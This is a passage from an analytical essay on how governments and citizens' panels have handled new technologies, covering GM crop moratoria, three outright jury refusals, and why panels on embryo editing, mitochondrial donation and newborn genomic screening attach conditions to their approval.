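The Commission proposed the labelling and traceability rules in 2001. The EU adopted them in September 2003, and they took effect in April 2004. In May, the Commission approved imports of an insect-resistant sweet maize for food, ending a halt in approvals that had lasted almost five years.

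The United States had challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization in May 2003. The Commission had proposed the rules two years before, so the complaint cannot have started work on them, although it may have hurried the last steps. Levidow thought at the time that the complaint might cause further delay by provoking resentment. In 2006, after the halt had ended, a WTO panel ruled that the halt had broken trade law in two respects. A country that adopts a moratorium may therefore have to defend it against its trading partners, and the United States and Canada have since called Switzerland's moratorium protectionist.

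GM crops were still grown in few European fields after the halt ended. The Commission approved dozens of them for import, but some governments kept voting against new crops, so labelling had evidently not been their only objection. Since 2015, each member state has been able to ban cultivation on its own territory.

### Britain's farm-scale trials

British companies agreed with the government in 1999 not to grow GM crops commercially until a large experiment had finished. The crops were herbicide-tolerant, so farmers could spray them with a weedkiller that destroys almost every other plant. Ecologists feared that this would leave fewer weeds and seeds for farmland insects and birds.

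The researchers used between 60 and 75 fields for each of four crops and divided every field in two. One half, chosen at random, received the GM crop and its matching weedkiller, and the other received a conventional variety with the farmer's usual weed control. Because both halves had the same farmer, the same weather and similar soil, a consistent difference between them would most likely come from the crop and the way the farmer sprayed it. The researchers then counted weeds, seeds and insects. They had chosen enough fields to probably detect a difference of 50% or more.

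They published the results for three spring-sown crops in October 2003 and for winter oilseed rape in March 2005.

| Crop | GM half compared with conventional half | Government decision |
|---|---|---|
| Beet | Fewer weeds and seeds, fewer bees and butterflies | Opposed cultivation |
| Spring oilseed rape | Fewer weeds and seeds, fewer butterflies | Opposed cultivation |
| Maize | More weeds and seeds, more bees and butterflies at some times of year | Approved in principle, with conditions |
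| Winter oilseed rape | Fewer broad-leaved weeds, more grasses, fewer bees and butterflies | No approval |

The researchers attributed the differences to the weedkillers, not to genetic modification itself. The maize result was harder to interpret because most farmers had sprayed the conventional half with atrazine, a powerful weedkiller that the EU decided to withdraw the same month the results appeared. A later analysis found that GM maize would still have an advantage without atrazine, but a smaller one.

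In March 2004 the government approved the maize on condition that farmers grew it as they had in the trials and that Bayer, which owned it, studied its effects again once atrazine was no longer in use. It also wanted the industry to fund any compensation for farmers whose crops were contaminated. Three weeks later Bayer gave up the maize, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. None of the four crops went on to commercial cultivation in Britain.

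The experiment settled one of the three worries that the two citizens' juries had raised, at least for these crops and weedkillers. It was not designed to test whether the food was safe or small farms would benefit.

### Do moratoria become permanent?

Three of these four moratoria ended, Cambridge's after seven months and the British and European ones after between four and five years. The Swiss one has lasted more than 20 years. A halt therefore need not be permanent, although people who object to moratoria often say that temporary halts never end. Four well-known cases can't show how often halts end.

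The objection is stronger if it concerns use rather than permission. The technology spread widely after the halt only in Cambridge. In Britain the maize failed commercially after the government had approved it, and in most of the EU, opposition to growing GM crops continued after the halt ended. A company that had waited five years for permission might reasonably feel that little had changed. But the British trials gave good reasons to keep two of the crops out of the fields, so their continued absence was a result of the evidence, not a failure of the moratorium.

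Research alone does not end a moratorium. Switzerland funded a wider range of studies than Britain and got a clearer answer, but its politicians renewed the moratorium on the basis of public opinion and the market for GM-free food, which no study of soil or insects could change. The British government had tied its decision to the effects on farmland wildlife, so it could decide differently on maize and beet when their results differed. A panel that wants a moratorium to lead to a decision based on evidence should check that the condition for ending it addresses the panel's real reason for wanting it. If members would still object after a reassuring study, asking for the study only postpones the argument.

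A moratorium must also leave room for research. Switzerland and Britain both allowed field trials while they banned commercial growing. Cambridge stopped the riskier experiments, so its board had to rely on what scientists had learned elsewhere. If every city had done the same, nobody would have gained the experience that later allowed the federal rules to be relaxed. But if only one city stops the experiments, scientists can move them elsewhere. The councillor Barbara Ackerman said they would work "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

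An end date does not guarantee that a moratorium will end, as the five Swiss extensions show, but it does force politicians to defend the halt in public every few years. The date is more useful when it comes with a task that somebody has the money and authority to carry out. It also matters whether the halt lasts until a study is finished or until a study shows that the technology is safe. In Britain, the companies had agreed to wait for the trial results, whatever they were, so the halt could end even though most of the crops did badly.

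## When do panels refuse whatever the conditions?

Unlike a moratorium, an outright refusal does not leave open what happens afterwards. Three well-documented refusals come from South Australia, Mali and the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh.

### South Australia, 2016

In 2015 Jay Weatherill, the premier of South Australia, set up a royal commission to ask whether the state should expand its nuclear industry. South Australia mined uranium but had no nuclear power stations, and so no spent fuel of its own. In May 2016 the commission recommended that the state accept other countries' spent fuel for a fee. The Ecologist's *No way! South Australians reject international nuclear waste dump* (2016), which opposed the plan, put the amount at 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste.

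The government then consulted the public through two citizens' juries. newDemocracy Foundation's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Engagement* (2016) explains that the first, with 50 members, chose the parts of the commission's 318-page report that everyone should discuss. The second had about 350 members, far more than usual. They met for six days over three weekends and heard more than 100 witnesses. They had to say under what circumstances, if any, the state could store and dispose of other countries' nuclear waste.

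Two thirds of the jurors rejected waste disposal in South Australia "under any circumstances", although they had been invited to set conditions, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. They objected on grounds of consent, economics, trust and safety. The other third supported going ahead under circumstances they set out.

The jurors wrote that Aboriginal elders had said no and that the government should stop ignoring them. Britain had tested atomic weapons at Maralinga, in the state's west, and one Aboriginal leader, Yami Lester, lost most of his sight as a result. In September 2016 his daughter Karina Lester challenged Premier Weatherill about the waste plan on national television. InDaily's *Nuclear citizens' jury* (2016) reports that he promised a dump would not happen without the explicit consent of the traditional owners. The jurors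 quoted this promise in their report. On this ground, they were applying a prior condition that the premier himself had set and that they believed had already failed.

On economics, the jurors objected that the commission's forecast assumed South Australia would win most of the world market with little or no competition. Nobody had asked potential customers what they would pay. The jurors also doubted that being first would help, citing MySpace, an early social network that Facebook overtook. A market study could have answered some of these objections, but the jurors treated the lack of one as a reason to spend nothing more on investigating. The French waste panel, by contrast, had asked for tests when it found gaps in the evidence.

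Their distrust of government may explain why they did not want even a study. They cited the collapse of the State Bank in 1991, the sale of the state electricity company in 1998, a scandal over a deal with Motorola and the troubled construction of a new hospital. Both main parties had been in power during these episodes. People who expect a government to go ahead whatever a study finds have little reason to ask for one.

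Safety is harder to separate from trust. The jurors pointed to lax environmental standards at Radium Hill, a uranium mine that closed in 1961, and to problems at a uranium plant in Port Pirie. These examples show how well the state had supervised dangerous sites, but they are little guide to whether deep rock can hold the waste. Much of the expert evidence on that was reassuring. Ian Hore-Lacy, an analyst at the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, was one of eight speakers on a safety panel, all of whom were positive. But jurors could choose which three of five panels to attend, and he estimated that only 200 to 220 came to his.

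### Did the South Australian jury lean towards no from the start?

The organisers sent invitations to randomly chosen households but told people the question before asking for volunteers. Some jurors complained in a minority report that this could have attracted too many opponents. Hore-Lacy, in *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, repeats the complaint and adds that jurors helped choose the witnesses, which in his view produced a panel of economists with too many sceptics. He also cites a random poll of 4,016 people, in which 42.2% supported further investigation and 36.8% opposed it.

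The gap between the poll and the verdict is too large to be chance. For recruitment alone to explain it, opponents must have been about 2.3 times as likely as supporters to join the jury, leaving aside people with no view. That is possible if opponents care strongly about the subject. But the gap may also reflect the six days jurors spent on the evidence, and the poll's question, which was about investigating the idea, a milder proposal than storing the waste. A survey of the jurors before the first session would have shown how many arrived opposed.

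Nigel McBride, who ran the state's chamber of business, thought the jury had too little time and had fallen back on fear: "When in doubt, say 'No'." The jury had six days, longer than most citizens' juries get, but the speakers on Hore-Lacy's panel had only five minutes each to discuss a project meant to last for generations.

Weatherill first responded that the debate was not over and that he had to consider all views in the community, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016). The head of the organisation that designed the jury accused the government of having "stopped listening", according to *Is South Australia's nuclear dumping plan dead?*, a post on the activist website linksunten. Within a week, the leader of the opposition had declared the plan dead, and McBride agreed that it could not survive both the jury and the opposition. In 2017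 Weatherill also called it dead and said his party would not pursue it in government, according to the same post. The jury's advice was not binding, but it left the premier defending an unpopular project without support from the other main party.

### Sikasso, Mali, 2006

In the mid-2000s, almost four million people in Mali were involved in growing cotton, which brought in between half and three quarters of the country's export earnings. Malian researchers and USAID, the American aid agency, had proposed a five-year plan to develop GM cotton that would make its own insecticide. Most Malians also cook with cottonseed oil, so GM cotton raised questions about food as well as farming.

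The regional government of Sikasso, in Mali's cotton-growing south, convened a jury of farmers for five days in January 2006. *Let the people decide* (Pimbert and Barry, 2021) is the organisers' account. Researchers drew 269 farmers at random from every district, then chose 45 of them, including 14 women, to reflect different sizes of farm. In the months before the hearings, the farmers widened the subject from GM crops to "GMOs and the Future of Farming in Mali". They deliberated in four groups, one each for large, medium and small producers and one for women, so that poorer farmers and women could speak freely.

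All 45 rejected GM crops for Mali, although the groups gave different reasons and wanted different things instead.

| Group | Main objections or demands | What they wanted instead |
|---|---|---|
| Large producers | Only large farms would profit; unforeseen risks; too few laboratories; religious and social ethics | Seed that Malian researchers had already bred; organic cotton |
| Medium producers | Research on traditional varieties, not GM ones | A role for farmers at every stage of research; organic farming |
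| Small producers | No GM research in Mali or in farmers' name | Checks on imported food |
| Women | A ban, with GM crops burned | Conservation of local seed; training in organic cotton and sesame |

The large producers expected to be the ones who would profit, but their first objection was that 98% of Malian producers farmed on a small scale and could not use the technology profitably. Published studies from China, India and South Africa had found that smallholders did profit from insect-resistant cotton, so the claim about profitability was disputed.

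The main weakness of the process was that four important supporters of GM crops or industrial cotton stayed away: Monsanto, USAID, the Syngenta Foundation and the French cotton company DAGRIS. The Syngenta Foundation's director said it would not take part in "something we cannot control". Monsanto stayed away but recommended a South African farmer who grew GM cotton, and he agreed to testify. Pimbert and Barry concede that the jury may therefore have heard a weaker case for some kinds of farming, but point out that the regional government had invited all four repeatedly over several months.

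The organisers acknowledge that they also campaigned for small farmers' control over food production. To guard against bias, they appointed an oversight panel under a former government minister, filmed the proceedings and housed the witnesses away from the farmers. The oversight panel judged the hearings balanced. This is useful evidence, but it is weaker because Pimbert and Barry sat on the committee that chose the panel.

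The Sikasso jury has been credited with the government's decision to postpone indefinitely the law that Mali needed before anyone could introduce GM crops. Mali passed a biosafety law at the end of 2008, so the delay lasted about three years. Neighbouring Burkina Faso went ahead with GM cotton in 2008, and by 2010 about 80,000 farmers were growing it. They got better yields with less spraying, but the fibres were shorter and sold for less, and the cotton companies gave up the crop from 2016. None of the four groups in Sikasso had listed fibre length among its objections. Refusing GM cotton would still have spared them this problem, but they would also have missed out on the better yields.

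### Andhra Pradesh, 2001

The Prajateerpu jury (Telugu for "people's verdict") judged a whole plan for the countryside, the state government's Vision 2020. The plan aimed to merge small farms, mechanise them and cut the share of people living off the land from 70% to 40%. In a state of about 70 million people, that meant roughly 21 million fewer living off the land. The World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) gave the government money.

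In *Prajateerpu* (Pimbert and Wakeford, 2002), the organisers recruited 19 jurors: small farmers near or below the poverty line, many of them women and from the lowest castes, plus one consumer from a city. The jurors considered three possible futures, each with its own half-hour video and advocates: Vision 2020, organic farming for export, and reliance on local food and markets. They could combine elements of all three.

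None of the jurors had heard of GM crops before. Four of the five main witnesses on the subject, including an executive from Syngenta, supported the crops, but the jury opposed GM crops, naming insect-resistant cotton and vitamin-enriched rice. It also opposed merging farms, contract farming, machines that replace labourers and the planned fall in the farming population, according to the verdict published in India Together's *Prajateerpu* (2001). The jurors wanted traditional and farm-saved seed, manure from their own animals, local markets and low-cost farming that would keep them out of debt.

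The jurors' experience with pesticides did much to shape their judgment. Companies had promised higher yields, but farmers had ended up poisoned or in debt. When a juror called Deevenamma asked an agriculture official about compensation for people killed by pesticides, he answered, "We cannot do anything. It is in the hands of God." A liability condition would have meant little to anyone who heard that answer.

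*Participatory processes for policy change* (Scoones and Thompson, 2003) summarises the long dispute that the verdict set off. The directors of the two British institutes behind the project argued that the three futures were so unequal that only one could have won, and that the organisers should have been clearer about having picked people likely to oppose the plan. Two researchers who had studied rural livelihoods in the state said that poor people there were not against new technology as such, but wanted to know about debts, hidden costs and jobs before deciding. DFID India's *Reflections on the e-forum and Prajateerpu report* (2003) objected to the suggestion that the department had callously driven farmers off the land, and denied that the department wholly endorsed industrial farming.

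In *Reflections on the e-forum on participatory processes for policy change*, Pimbert and Wakeford (2003) admitted that in two places they had made a claim or implied a motive without giving all their evidence, but they defended the method by pointing to the independent observers under a retired judge of India's Supreme Court. John Gaventa, writing in *Contributions on issues of representation in citizen juries and similar participatory approaches* (Stirling, Gaventa and colleagues, 2003), defended the choice of jurors because the organisers had explained it openly. He wondered whether anyone would have complained about rigour if the jurors had favoured the government's plan.

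Both sides have a point, because nineteen people chosen for their poverty could show how the plan looked to those with most to lose, but not what the state's farmers as a whole would accept. India approved insect-resistant cotton in 2002, and within about ten years it covered most of the country's cotton land, including in Andhra Pradesh. Some farmers may have had little other seed to buy, but such wide adoption makes general opposition unlikely.

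The refusal was also less complete than it sounded. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science who took part in the dispute, called the verdict a resounding no to Vision 2020 but not to every part of it in all circumstances. Some of the jurors' remarks support his reading. One said they were not against trade and would accept exports of medicinal plants on the condition that local needs came first.

### What the refusals have in common

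In all three places, jurors doubted that the authorities could or would protect them. But distrust alone does not make a panel refuse. The Danish and Australian GM panels of 1999 also thought their authorities were inadequate and asked for stronger ones, apparently believing that their governments could build them. The South Australian jurors had concluded from decades of failures that their government could not, so there was nobody they could ask to meet a condition.

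Farmers in Mali and Andhra Pradesh also expected other people to get most of the gains. This was less true of South Australia, which would have earned the fees, although the jurors doubted the figures. The Danish panel of 1999 saw few or no direct benefits in GM food and still gave conditional approval. But its members did not expect to lose much, whereas the jurors in Andhra Pradesh feared for their work and land.

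The owners' lack of consent mattered most in South Australia. Better engineering or stricter monitoring cannot make up for it, because the objection is to going ahead against the owners' wishes. Consent can still be a condition of approval, as it was for the site of Canada's repository, but the South Australian jurors thought the owners had already refused.

Having an acceptable alternative is the factor that best fits all three refusals. South Australia could leave the waste with the countries that had produced it, while the French and British panels had to deal with waste already in their own countries. The farmers in Mali had local seed and organic cotton, and those in Andhra Pradesh had watched a video about local farming. But Danish and French shoppers could buy ordinary food instead of GM food, and the panels there set conditions rather than refusing. Perhaps an alternative matters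 more when organisers present it to the panel, which they hardly did in France.

Michel Pimbert helped to organise both farmers' juries, so their shared features may reflect his approach as much as the farmers' circumstances. An earlier farmers' jury in Karnataka, also in southern India, was more divided. Some members feared any contact with multinational companies, but others would accept GM crops that were not for food. If a company's seed failed, the jury also wanted the company to compensate the farmers and buy the whole crop at double the price.

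Three refusals are too few to separate four possible causes, especially when most of the causes were present each time. The South Australian jury also shows that none of them leads every individual to refuse. More than 100 of its members knew of the same elders' objections, history of government failures and option of not importing the waste, but still named circumstances in which they would go ahead.

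## Why do panels attach conditions instead of saying yes or no?

The South Australian jurors were asked under what circumstances they would accept the proposal, and two thirds of them still refused. Most panels on new technologies do attach conditions, sometimes even when asked for a plain yes or no. Why they do so affects how much the conditions should count. If the conditions come from the members' own judgement, a government that drops them loses the panel's approval. If they come mainly from the wording of the question or from the witnesses, another organiser could have got a different list from the same people.

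### Four explanations

Panels may attach conditions as a reasoned response to not knowing what a technology will do. The best evidence that ordinary people think this way is *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001), for which Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues ran 55 group discussions in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain. The participants treated uncertainty as a normal part of life, although many officials believed that the public wanted zero risk. They objected to institutions that denied uncertainty, and they asked what plans existed for unforeseen harm, who would be responsible for it and whether regulators were strong enough to control large companies.

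Wynne argues that people who cannot check a scientific claim judge the institution that makes it, and that this is sensible. He studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where the government restricted sales after fallout from the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Officials first expected the restrictions to last three weeks, but some farms remained under them until 2012. The scientists had assumed that the soil would soon lock in the radioactive caesium, as clay does, but much of the hill land is acid peat. Farmers who later distrusted the same scientists had reason to doubt their forecasts, even if they knew little about caesium. If panel members reason this way, we would expect them to ask for monitoring, liability rules and independent regulators even when nobody has suggested them, and to ask for fewer safeguards where they trust the authorities.

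Panels may also attach conditions as a compromise. Members who like a technology and members who fear it can both sign a report that allows it under strict rules. If so, juries that vote would need conditions less than panels that must agree, and the conditions would mostly concern the points on which members disagree.

Another possible explanation is that the organisers asked for conditions. A panel asked "under what conditions?" can't answer yes or no. If so, the same people should give a plainer answer when asked a yes-or-no question.

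Finally, panels may attach conditions because they choose from options that experts and regulators supply. Members have a few days to learn about a subject from people who already discuss it in terms of licences, trials and labels. If this explanation is right, the panels' conditions should closely resemble what those people had proposed.

### Levidow's criticism

In *Democratizing Agri-Biotechnology?*, Levidow (2009) compared public participation exercises on GM crops in Denmark, Germany, France and Britain. Some participants asked whether the crops suited sustainable farming at all, or who would control the food chain. According to Levidow, these questions generally ended up as regulatory criteria and control measures. Participants could influence how strictly a government regulated GM crops, but not whether it promoted them.

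His starkest example is a 1991–92 assessment of crops that tolerate weedkiller. A Berlin research centre ran it with about 50 people, including supporters, opponents and regulators, rather than a lay panel. Environmental groups wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds, and the organisers refused. Critics had to provide evidence of risk. Supporters were supposed to show benefits, but a crop could still be approved if they failed to do so. The environmental groups withdrew before the exercise reported its conclusions.

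*Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* (Levidow, 2007) traces the narrow question back to industrial policy. In 1993 the European Commission described the whole agri-food industry as dependent on genetic modification. Officials who believed that had little reason to ask citizens whether to go ahead.

If Levidow is right, panels that compare a technology with real alternatives should be more likely to reject it. The farmers in Andhra Pradesh, who compared three futures for the countryside, rejected GM crops. But they also differed from European panels in income, occupation and experience of pesticide companies, so it is unclear whether comparing alternatives led to the rejection.

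### The embryo jury's question

The embryo-editing jury had to decide whether there were "any circumstances" for considering a change in the law. This made it hard to answer no, because a juror who could imagine even one acceptable case, now or in the future, had to say yes.

When the UK citizens' jury on human embryo editing first voted, on its second day, 16 jurors said yes, two said no and three did not know. Some then complained that the word "any" made the question leading. Jurors also debated the difference between "circumstances" and "conditions", according to Curato, Parry and van Dijk's *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*. The discussion let them raise concerns outside the original question, such as access to healthcare. Most of those who answered the evaluators' survey still thought the original question was the right one to ask.

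The organisers had planned to finish with another yes-or-no vote, but they replaced it with a scale from 0 to 10 after staff discussed how a simple vote might polarise the group. Jurors used the scale on the third day and again at the end.

| Position on the scale | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10: the government should be debating a change now | 5 | 13 |
| 7–8: it should consider a change, but only with strong guarantees and conditions | 11 | 4 |
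| 6: uncertain, leaning towards yes with conditions | 3 | 2 |
| 2–3: perhaps in the future, but not now | 2 | 2 |
| 0: never | 0 | 0 |

The published result of 17 to 4 appears to count every score of 8 or more as a yes. Two of the other four jurors were leaning towards yes, and the remaining two thought a change might be acceptable one day. Nobody rejected the technology for good, so the jury was less divided than the published result makes it look.

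The organisers also asked for conditions when the jurors began to write. Facilitators sorted the jurors' notes into three columns, one of them for things they would want to see before the law changed, and the jurors concentrated on that one. Each juror could pick up to nine topics from it. The vote was supposed to shorten the list, but the jury kept every topic because even the least popular, consent, got four votes. The jurors then drafted each recommendation on a worksheet that said some things "need to be in place before any decisions are made" and began the next line with "There needs to be". The worksheet had no space for approving or refusing without conditions.

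The worksheet explains the form of the 15 recommendations better than their content. Among other things, the jurors wanted:

- a law against discrimination based on whether someone's genome had been edited;
- free treatment on the National Health Service (NHS);
- a record of why the parents and doctors had chosen editing, which the child could later ask to see;
- editing only for people who could not use embryo testing, or for whom it had failed.

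Support ranged from 15 of the 21 jurors for the last of these to 20 for several others, according to Wellcome Connecting Science.

Wynne's argument about institutions fits the jurors' conditions better than ignorance of physical effects does. Such ignorance cannot account for most of the conditions, because the organisers had told the jurors to assume that editing would work perfectly. Only one of the 15 recommendations is mainly about unintended consequences, and even that one largely concerns groups that society already marginalises. Most of the others concern unfairness that anyone could foresee. Jurors doubted that the NHS could offer equal access, and asked how anyone would carry out their recommendations if such institutions were already failing.

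The scores rose while the jurors were drafting, perhaps because having the conditions on paper reassured hesitant jurors. But the label at the top of the scale was about when the government should debate a change, so a juror could score 10 and still want every condition.

### A yes-or-no charge on mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors combine the parents' main DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. In 2017 a jury of 14 Australians with no experience of the disease met for a day and a half to decide whether Australia should allow the procedure.

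In *Public attitudes towards novel reproductive technologies*, Newson, De Lacey and colleagues report that 11 jurors said yes, seven of them with conditions such as limits on who could use the technique. The other three jurors said no or not yet. The Mito Foundation, a charity for people with mitochondrial disease, paid for part of the study but had no role in the discussion or the analysis.

Half of the jurors attached conditions to a yes, although the charge had not asked for any. Four gave a plain yes, which suggests that the wording of a charge matters. But the group was so small that the share of similar jurors who would add conditions could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. The embryo jury also differed from this one in technology, members and length, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the wording.

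A second panel discussed mitochondrial donation for the Australian government over two weekends in 2019. It was asked what the wider community would think once people generally understood the issues. In NHMRC's *Citizens' Panel Position Statement*, which the members wrote themselves, a majority favoured allowing the technique. They wanted independent oversight, use only to avoid mitochondrial disease, regular reviews, protection for everyone involved if something went wrong, and long-term monitoring of the next generation. A small minority opposed it, partly because there were "too many unknowns".

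In response to the unknowns, the majority also argued that by the time Parliament had changed the law and a clinic was ready, there would be more results from children born abroad and time for more studies on large animals. They worried that constant testing could turn a healthy child into a patient. They therefore wanted doctors to encourage follow-up but not require it, although voluntary follow-up makes a rare late effect easier to miss. The members weakened one of the usual conditions after weighing its drawbacks, so they did more than copy a standard list.

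Australia legalised mitochondrial donation on 30 March 2022, the second jurisdiction in the world to do so, according to *The Parliamentary Inquiry into Mitochondrial Donation Law Reform (Maeve's Law) Bill 2021*. Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2020–21* (2021) describes a "staged and cautious approach" in which research and a clinical trial come first, and ordinary clinics can offer the technique only after a review and further changes to the law. Progress Educational Trust's *Legalisation of mitochondrial donation in Australia* says the first phase is meant to gather evidence on whether the technique is safe, practical and effective.

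Staff at the mitoHOPE programme, which is running the trial, must obtain separate licences for research and training before they can treat anyone. They have received the first, which lets them practise on human eggs donated for research (mitoHOPE Program, *mitoHOPE awarded first pre-clinical research licence*). In August 2026, they expected the first participants to join the trial in the second half of 2027, depending on the remaining licences (mitoHOPE Program, *Progress*).

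The 2019 panel had mentioned "initial stages" only in passing, so politicians went further than the citizens in setting conditions. The politicians had no facilitator's worksheet and could have voted for a simple yes, so conditional approval evidently doesn't come only from lay people or from the way organisers run panels. But the politicians may have learned from the same experts as the citizens, so the law is not evidence against the menu explanation.

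### Do panels that vote set fewer conditions?

If panels attached conditions mainly to reach agreement, they should need fewer of them when they can vote. In March 2025, 30 Australian jurors considered whether to use genomics in newborn screening, in which laboratories test a few drops of blood from almost every baby for serious diseases. Their task was to decide under what circumstances, "if any", genomics should be used. A recommendation normally needed the support of at least 24 jurors (Aquino, Scarfe and colleagues, *Genomic Newborn Screening*, 2026).

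The jury approved sequencing a baby's whole genome if a list of conditions was met. All 30 jurors supported eight of the 11 recommendations, including an independent national regulator, public funding and a consent process that starts before birth. These were not concessions by one side to the other in a close vote.

The jurors disagreed about how much of the data to keep. Nine wanted laboratories to extract and keep only information that doctors already understand and can act on. The other 21 wanted to keep all the data, partly because it might help research or the child later. The jury reached no compromise and reported the split. The 2019 panel also recorded "mixed views" on paying egg donors and on letting them stay anonymous.

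| Panel | Charge | How members decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrial donation, 2017 | Should Australia allow it? | Majority decision | 4 yes, 7 yes with conditions, 3 no or not yet |
| Mitochondrial donation, 2019 | What would an informed community think? | Joint statement | Majority in favour, with conditions; small minority against |
| Genome editing, 2021 | Under what conditions might it be acceptable? | Joint recommendations | Conditional approval by the majority |
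| Embryo editing, 2022 | Are there any circumstances for considering a change? | Scale, then a vote on each recommendation | 15 recommendations, with 15 to 20 supporters each |
| Newborn screening, 2025 | Under what circumstances, if any? | 24 of 30 votes needed | Approval with conditions; 21 to 9 split on data |

Panels commonly attach conditions under all of these rules. Panels that must agree can also give an unconditional answer, as the Danish panel of 1987 did on government funding. Compromise therefore cannot be the main reason for conditions.

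Disagreement among members may affect how panels word their conditions. The newborn-screening jury redrafted its recommendations after several rounds of comments, so members could have settled their differences before the final vote. The genome editing jury also ended with a joint list, though its members still held very different views. Nicol, Rudge and colleagues report in *Genome editing* that some of the 23 jurors had reservations about any form of editing, while others worried that too much regulation would slow it down. Both groups could accept a phrase like "properly regulated" because each could take it to mean different rules.

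### Do the conditions come from experts?

The genome editing jury is the best evidence for the menu explanation. Its members wanted editing used only to relieve suffering, improve quality of life or prevent deaths in childhood. They also wanted more research, fair access, informed consent and regular reviews. Nicol and colleagues remark that these views largely matched the reports of scientific and policy bodies. Most of the French GM panel's requests had also been circulating before it met, and the Cambridge board took its extra safeguard from a university study.

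Resemblance alone does not prove copying, though, since two groups can want the same safeguard without one having got the idea from the other. Participants in the 2001 group discussions had no expert witnesses to follow and no joint verdict to write, yet they still asked about long-term effects, responsibility for harm and the strength of regulators, which are the worries behind many panels' conditions. Because the researchers did not ask for a verdict, we cannot tell from the discussions how many participants would have approved GM crops with conditions and how many would have refused them. Wynne had also long argued that institutions lay behind public concern, and a different team might have emphasised other remarks.

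The embryo jury offers a little more evidence. Jurors made recommendations on insurance and discrimination law, though none of the scheduled talks was specifically about either. A speaker or the briefing booklet may have mentioned them. Jurors also heard a talk on whether to extend the 14-day limit on embryo research, but made no recommendation about it. They could send questions to experts outside the room, but could not call new witnesses.

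Organisers also influenced which concerns got attention. Curato and colleagues observed that jurors from ethnic minorities raised structural inequality but got little response at their tables. Facilitators passed this on, and the lead experts then spoke about inequality to the whole jury. The jurors eventually agreed to include it in every recommendation. Without the staff's help, the concern might have gone no further. The evaluators did not examine the discussions that led to the jury's design or the writing of its report, where organisers could also have influenced the result.

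Organisers can make it harder for people to express doubts about institutions when they remove the sources of claims. For Britain's 2003 public debate on GM crops, the organisers gave focus groups a workbook of opposing views with the sources deleted. Levidow notes that people often judge expert opinions by the institution behind them, and that these participants had little basis for doing so. A group given such material might well ask for more safety tests when its members would rather have asked who was running them.

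### Experiments on wording and changes of opinion

The cleanest test would be to give similar panels different instructions on the same technology, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Surveys show that wording can greatly affect individuals' answers. In an American experiment in 1940, 62% of respondents said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. In later experiments, explicitly offering a middle option typically raised the share choosing it by 10 to 20 percentage points.

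"Yes, with conditions" is a kind of middle option, so including it in the question probably draws some people who would otherwise have said yes or no. The effect might be smaller in a panel, because members have days to think and can object to the question, as the embryo jurors did. It might also be larger, because they spend those days working on the question they were given.

Comparing opinions before and after deliberation can show whether people become more inclined to set conditions as they learn. The genome editing project surveyed its jurors before, during and after the event and also recruited 21 people who did not attend. This design can separate the jury's effect from changes in public opinion, but it cannot isolate the effect of the jury's charge, because every juror received the same one. In the British debate of 2003, 77 people discussed GM crops in small groups, spent two weeks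 finding out more and then met again. The organisers found that participants' attitudes had hardened and their worries had grown, so learning about a technology evidently does not always move people towards a conditional yes.

### Ambiguity aversion and choice deferral

Psychologists have found that people dislike unknown odds even in trivial choices. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People choose a colour and win a prize if they draw it. Most prefer the first urn whichever colour they choose, although they have no reason to think the second is worse. This preference is called ambiguity aversion, and it might make a panel wary of a technology whose risks nobody can estimate.

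People's aversion to unknown odds depends on whether they compare them with known odds. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky (1995) asked people how much they would pay for a bet with known odds, a bet with unknown odds, or both. Those who considered both bets offered about $24 for the known odds and $15 for the unknown ones. Those who saw only one bet offered about $18, whichever it was. A panel that judges a single technology might therefore feel less aversion than one that compares it with a familiar product.

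People also put off choices that are hard to justify. Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) asked students to imagine that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap holiday. Among those told they had passed, 54% bought it, as did 57% of those told they had failed. Among those who did not yet know the result, only 32% bought it, and 61% paid a $5 fee to keep the offer open until they found out. Many were apparently paying to wait for news that would not have changed their decision. Some panels may likewise ask for another study when its results would not change theirs.

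These findings are hard to apply to panels. The students chose alone, for themselves and within minutes, whereas panel members discuss a public decision for days and have to give reasons. Steffen Keck, Enrico Diecidue and David Budescu (2014) found that people's choices became more neutral towards ambiguity after they had talked to others. Ambiguity aversion could also lead a panel to refuse, so it does not explain why members choose conditions. In the newborn-screening jury, 21 of the 30 members wanted to keep genetic information that nobody can yet interpret, which suggests the opposite of ambiguity aversion. Choice deferral is closer to a moratorium or a prior condition than to monitoring, which lets the technology start.

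### Which explanation fits best

The evidence favours a version of the reasoned-answer explanation in which members respond to the institutions in charge as well as to gaps in the science. This explains the worries people raised in 2001 without hearing witnesses or writing a joint report, the conditions that half of the 2017 jury added when asked a yes-or-no question, and the embryo jury's demands after the organisers had ruled out technical failure. The explanation also has to include concern about fairness, which was behind many of the embryo jury's conditions. People who trusted the NHS completely might still have wanted a law against discrimination.

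The wording of the charge and the worksheets probably affects how many conditions a panel produces, and it can hide the fact that some members would have simply said yes or no. When the organisers have asked jurors to complete the sentence "There needs to be", 15 recommendations are not evidence of 15 strong convictions.

It is much harder to tell whether members reasoned their way to a condition or took it from the options presented to them. When a witness recommends an independent regulator and the panel then asks for one, members may have copied the idea or recognised it as a good answer to a worry they already had. A survey of their worries before they met any expert would help distinguish the two, but most published reports give only the final list of conditions. Levidow's criticism would still apply even if every condition came from the members themselves, because people can reason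 carefully about how to control a technology without having had a real chance to choose an alternative.

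## Is approval with conditions a sound way to decide when outcomes cannot be foreseen?

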